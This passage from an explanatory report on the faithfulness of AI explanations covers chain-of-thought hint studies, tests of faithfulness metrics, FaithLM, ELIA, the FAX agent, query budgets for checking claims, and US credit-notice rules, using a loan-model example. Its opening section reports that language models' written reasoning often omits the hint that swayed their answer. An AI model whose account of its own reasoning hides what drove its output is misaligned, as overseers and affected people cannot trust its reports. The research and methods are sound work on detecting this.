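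*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't list every influence. The paper samples many explanations for the same question and measures how often at least one of them mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, the rate with 16 explanations rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more explanations made little difference.

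The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is reasonable, but the high figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it. A rejected applicant receives only one letter, and calling it incomplete doesn't help her much if it leaves out the fact that decided her case.

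### Testing the tests

Other tests alter the written reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes, paraphrase it or replace it with dots. If the answer stays the same with the dots, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked whether seven such tests can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They gave two copies of a language model different false facts, mostly by stating them in the prompt. For example, the singer Rihanna might be a researcher for one copy and a lawyer for the other. Both copies should then answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They applied each test to this explanation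 and to "she is a lawyer" on the same copy. They call the share of cases in which the test scores the faithful explanation higher its causal diagnosticity, and take 0.5 as the level of chance.

No test was significantly better than chance on both models and all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, but only five of those results were significant. The test that replaced the reasoning with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time on one fact-checking model and 28% on the other. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

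One test inserts a random word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. This test scored at or near zero throughout because it returns only yes or no, so both explanations usually get the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The low scores therefore don't mean that the test always chose the wrong explanation. Even a yes-or-no test that judged each explanation at random would score only 0.25. The graded version of the dots test scored 0.824 on one task, but the yes-or-no version scored 0.008 on the same task.

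The answer key is also uncertain in places. If the edited copy adopted the false facts, it should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did so on the fact-checking task, but it did so in fewer than half of the pairs on a task about analogies between countries and cities, perhaps because the facts were too well known to override. The fact-checking results are therefore more trustworthy, but even there the dots test gave opposite results for two models of similar size.

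### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, propose a different test: if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should change the answer. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives this formula, where f is the model's output, X the question and ¬E the opposite of the explanation:

score = f(X) − f(X with ¬E added)

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's answer by adding a statement that contradicts the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. In one example, a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. It answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the researchers add the statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers yes. This test can be used on reasons that aren't stated in the question, which researchers couldn't check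 by deleting words from it.

But the changed answer shows only that the model responds to the added statement. Suppose the lender's language model rejected an application that didn't mention credit history, and the letter blamed the applicant's short credit history. Adding "the applicant has a long credit history" to the application could well turn the rejection into an approval. The test would then score the invented reason as faithful, even if credit history had played no part in the first decision.

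FaithLM also uses the score to improve explanations. A second language model rewrites the explanation for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if contradicting the explanation flips the answer. This search could raise the score without making the explanation more faithful, as happened with image maps. The 2024 version also reports that the improved explanations are more similar to ones written by people, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

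Some written explanations make a claim that a single query can check. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tests whether models behave consistently with their own explanations, including counterfactual ones. For example, a model might rewrite a film review so that it would classify the review differently, and researchers can submit the new version to see whether it does. Llama 2 and Mistral gave consistently faithful counterfactuals only when judging film reviews, and Falcon did not do well on any task. These models are old, but the check is still useful because the claim is as exact as "with an income of 39 you would have been approved".

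### Summaries of explanations

Language models can also make other explanations easier to read. In ELIA, the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B receives each heat map or circuit graph with a list of its main numbers and writes a short summary in plain language. The summary introduces errors of its own, so ELIA splits it into claims and compares each with the data behind the picture. For heat maps based on gradients, 59 of 68 claims (86.8%) passed. For the other kinds of summary, between 88.0% and 100% passed. If a summary makes five claims, each with an independent 86.8% chance of being right, the whole summary is right about half the time.

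Even a perfect score would only show that the summary matches the analysis. For a circuit graph, a transcoder approximates parts of OLMo-2, and Qwen labels the internal features and then summarises the labelled graph. A summary that repeats a wrong label still passes the check. Eidt and Feldhus test the graphs separately and find that removing the selected internal features and paths changes OLMo-2's output much more than removing random ones. This supports the choice of internal features but doesn't test their labels.

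The students answered nearly all the comprehension questions correctly, with average scores of 0.95 for novices and 1.00 for experts. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the summaries helped close the gap between the two groups. But every student had the summaries, so the questions may just have been easy. The study found no significant link between experience and score, but with only 18 people, this is weak evidence that experience made no difference.

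People make mistakes in summaries too. The ELIA paper describes its circuit summaries as having "uniformly perfect scores", but its table gives 96.0% to 97.8%. A reader can find that mistake in a minute because the table is short, but finding one in a summary of 200,000 token scores is much harder unless the summary links each claim to the few scores behind it. ELIA shows supporting evidence beside each claim, but a reader still has to test OLMo-2 itself to find out whether those scores are faithful to the model.

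## How can a user check one particular explanation?

A user can check an explanation by restating it as a claim about the model that could be false, and then running the model to test that claim. In practice, people most often compare explanations with expert knowledge, as did 15 of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. This comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is true of the model, so a loan expert might well have approved of the invented letter about credit history.

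### Testing "income was the main reason for the refusal"

The statement "income was the main reason for the refusal" can't be false until someone says what "main" means. One precise version is that giving the rejected applicant somebody else's income would turn her refusal into an approval more often than giving her somebody else's debt or years at an address. A user with access to the lender's model and records can test this in six steps:

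1. Write down which change should alter the output, and which changes should alter it less often.
2. Choose the comparison cases before running the model. For income, these are real applicants whose debt and years at the address are close to hers, so that their incomes are realistic for someone in her position. For debt, they are applicants with a similar income and a similar number of years, and likewise for years.
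3. Put each comparison applicant's income into her application, leave the rest alone, and record the decision. Do the same for debt and years.
4. Compare the result with a random explanation of the same size. With three features, the only rivals to income are debt and years. If an explanation named four of 1,821 features, the user would replace random sets of four.
5. Repeat with new random seeds, for the draw of comparison cases and also for the explanation method if it uses sampling. If a second run of the method puts debt first, the explanation makes no stable claim.
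6. Report each share with an interval.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A user who picked a single comparison after seeing the results could choose to blame either income or debt, as the two approved applicants in the earlier table show. Using only approved applicants who match her in everything but income would also be a mistake, because giving her their income would make her inputs identical to theirs. The model would then approve her every time, so the test could not show the claim to be false.

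Suppose the test results in approval for 41% of the borrowed incomes, 6% of the borrowed debts and 2% of the borrowed years. With a margin of 5 points, the interval for income is 36% to 46% and neither of the others goes above 11%, so the claim passes.

### What the test costs

Each query gives an exact answer for one comparison case, so the uncertainty comes only from which cases the user happened to draw. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on it. If p is the true share of cases in which the decision flips, and p̂ is the share among n independent draws, then:

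P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

For a margin t of 5 points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, so n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 queries. This number doesn't depend on how many features the model has. A common approximation based on the bell curve gives 385, but Hoeffding's figure is valid for any true share.

A user who tests several claims together can apply the Bonferroni correction, so that all the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence:

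| Claims tested together | Queries per claim | Total queries | Time at a millisecond each | Time at a second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 | under a second | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 958 | 2,874 | 3 seconds | 48 minutes |
| 1,821 | 2,240 | about 4.1 million | 68 minutes | 47 days |

Few users need the last row. If an explanation names four features, testing those four takes about 4,100 queries, plus those needed for the comparison with random sets. An attribution method can therefore save work by narrowing down which claims to test, even if its faithfulness is doubtful.

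### What a passed test leaves open

The result covers only the claim tested. It doesn't confirm that income accounts for 35 of the applicant's 58 missing points, because the test didn't use that number. It also doesn't show what would happen if her income and debt changed together.

The result also applies only to the kind of cases sampled. The 41% describes incomes among people with debts like hers, and the share might differ in another region or year. If the lender retrains the model, the user has to repeat the check. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. A sample of 738 would miss a quirk that affects one comparison case in 10,000 about 93% of the time.

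### Asking the model directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing about a model's behaviour near a case. It recommends querying the model directly, which a user can do by computing its outputs for nearby inputs.

The paper's own experiments show how few queries a check can take. To test whether raising a feature raised the output, the researchers made 20 copies of a case, moved the feature up or down by at most a tenth of its range, and compared the average outputs in the two directions. Their SHAP settings for tables, with 500 subsets and 100 background cases, imply up to 50,000 outputs per case, yet SHAP's accuracy was mostly close to chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because the researchers used the 20 queries to define the right answer. But a user who can state a question precisely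 enough to score an explanation's answer can usually test it directly by querying the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove how many queries it takes to detect whether a model responds to a feature at all. The user tries n random values of the feature within a range of width δ. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range, and can't change faster than L per unit, the user detects the change with a probability of at least:

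1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of landing where the output differs, so five queries detect the change 92% of the time. The test gives no false alarms, because a model that doesn't use the feature returns the same output every time.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that could act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, according to the paper. At the same rate of growth, 20 features would take about 200 million. Estimating how often a decision flips takes far fewer queries because it measures an average, whereas this test has to find an effect wherever it is. The user also needs to know L, which is seldom easy for a neural network.

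### A program that tests its own explanation

A language model can restate and test an explanation for the user. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built FAX, a system that does this for explanations of other models. FAX runs explanation methods such as SHAP, drafts an answer to the user's question, and splits the draft into separate claims. Claims that rest only on SHAP or on the language model's general knowledge need testing, and FAX can run up to three tests on each. A test either edits the input and records the target model's decision or searches for an edit that changes the decision. FAX keeps the claims that the results support, removes or rewrites those they contradict, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

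FAX was tested on Crafter, a computer game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The test used three players trained with different rewards, for finding diamonds, hoarding items or avoiding violence. A draft explanation might be that a player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX would remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still made the pickaxe.

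To score an explanation, the language model that FAX runs on, Qwen3-32B, derived five predictions from it about what the player would do in altered scenes. The researchers then ran the player in those scenes. These are the average shares of correct predictions over 41 questions:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 |
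| FAX without the testing step | 0.17 |
| FAX with a general self-review instead of tests | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

Asking the language model to review its own drafts achieved almost nothing, while testing the same drafts on the player raised the score by 0.22 in a direct comparison (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). All the versions that used a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so a reader couldn't have told the good explanations from the bad ones by their style.

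More than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because FAX filters its claims with the same kind of edit that the researchers used for scoring, which gives it an advantage over methods that never see such edits. Kim and colleagues note that they didn't test a rival system that made the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims, and that the study had no human participants. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

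FAX can reject a true claim as well, because removing a feature changes nothing if another feature can take its place.

On three familiar tables about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX scored 0.70 and the language model without tools scored 0.74. Random guessing would score 0.5. The language model could predict from general knowledge how a diabetes model would respond to a higher glucose level. A check on a familiar subject therefore needs claims that someone relying on general knowledge would get wrong.

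### Who can run these tests

All of these tests require someone to run the model, and the people with most at stake usually can't.

| What the check needs | Developer | Outside auditor with query access | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on altered cases | As often as necessary | Up to an agreed limit | No |
| Realistic comparison cases | From its own records | Only if the lender supplies them | No |
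| Looking inside the model or retraining it | Yes | No | No |
| Knowing whether the application data are correct | Partly | Partly | Yes |

An auditor with 100 queries can estimate a share only to within about 14 points. That would be enough to confirm that income matters more than debt in the example above, but not to distinguish 41% from 35%. The auditor also has to trust that the lender has connected the interface to the model that made the decisions. The auditor could catch a crude substitution by resubmitting old applications and comparing the answers with the recorded decisions.

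The applicant could reapply with a higher income, but that would be only a single query, and her debt may also have changed by then. If an explanation names debt, she can check whether the lender has the right figure more easily than any developer can.

### What a US lender has to tell her

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. The reasons must therefore be faithful to the system even if they seem implausible to the applicant.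 For example, the lender has to name "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

It requires very little detail, however. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The interpretation also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice to the rejected applicant could read "income, debt, length of residence", which are all the features in the model. Every rejected applicant could receive that same notice, and it would give them no prediction to test. In a model with 1,821 features, four reasons cover about 0.2% of them, and if the effects are small and evenly spread, perhaps no four deserve to be called principal.

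Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, although federal guidance on complex models has changed recently. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence. A note added that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. A final rule from the CFPB (2026), in effect since July 21, 2026, changed other parts of Regulation B, such as the provisions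 on disparate impact (practices that disadvantage a group without mentioning it). Shanklin and colleagues find that the rule left the notice requirements in place.

### Which reasons count as principal

The official interpretation accepts various methods of choosing the reasons and gives two examples. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods assume that the points for one factor don't depend on the others, but in the loan model the points for debt depend on income.

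Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that can handle such interactions, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that a notice can list, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value against a single approved reference profile, and the notice lists the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues find that, among these choices, the legal setting gives good support for a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, applicants are supposed to learn where they fell short, and one of the regulator's examples uses people who barely passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

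In the loan model, requiring the reference to be exactly on the line still leaves several to choose from. The applicant would reach 50 with an income of 39, a debt of 1 or 20 years at her address, and each of these is 19 units from her present value. Which is closest depends on how the lender compares a thousand in income with a year at an address, and the formula doesn't specify that.

The setting gives less support to the way Shapley values divide interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than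 correcting either missed payments or inquiries. If the applicant needed a reduction of 3.5 for approval, and the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would be enough to get her approved.

Four queries, each changing one factor to its reference value, would reveal this. But ranking factors by single changes can miss factors that interact. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't specify how to treat interactions. Listing four reasons in the notice would avoid the conflict in their example, but not in a model with ten factors.

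### Using a model that needs no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of complex models with separate explanations. An explanation that matched a complex model on every input would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If users can't tell where, they can't fully trust the explanation or the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, define an interpretable model as one whose logic its designers state explicitly and keep small enough for a person to follow.

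The argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model, and weaker against a narrow statement such as "with an income of 39 you would have been approved", which doesn't approximate anything.

Interpretable models also become unreadable when they have many features. A linear model with 1,821 coefficients takes as long to read as a list of 1,821 attributions, and an additive model of that size has 1,821 curves. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a formula with only eight features predicted its output less accurately than people who saw no formula. Under Moshkovitz and colleagues' definition, such large models don't count as interpretable, so a user who wants an interpretable model has to find out whether a small one predicts well enough. But even when a linear model is too large to read, each coefficient is exactly what the model uses, so checking it doesn't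 take 738 queries.

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies with the data. On the income table in Kaur and colleagues' study, the additive model was almost as accurate as the model that had to be explained with SHAP. Steerling-8B, which has a built-in layer of readable concepts, came fairly close to open language models of similar size. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable version, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

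A lender can measure the accuracy it would lose by using a small model more easily than it can measure an explanation's faithfulness. It can train a small model and a large one on the same records and compare their predictions with whether borrowers later repaid, at least for the applicants it approved. If the small model does nearly as well, the lender loses little accuracy by using it and no longer needs to validate a separate explanation. It would still have to choose a reference for comparison before naming the main reason for a decision.
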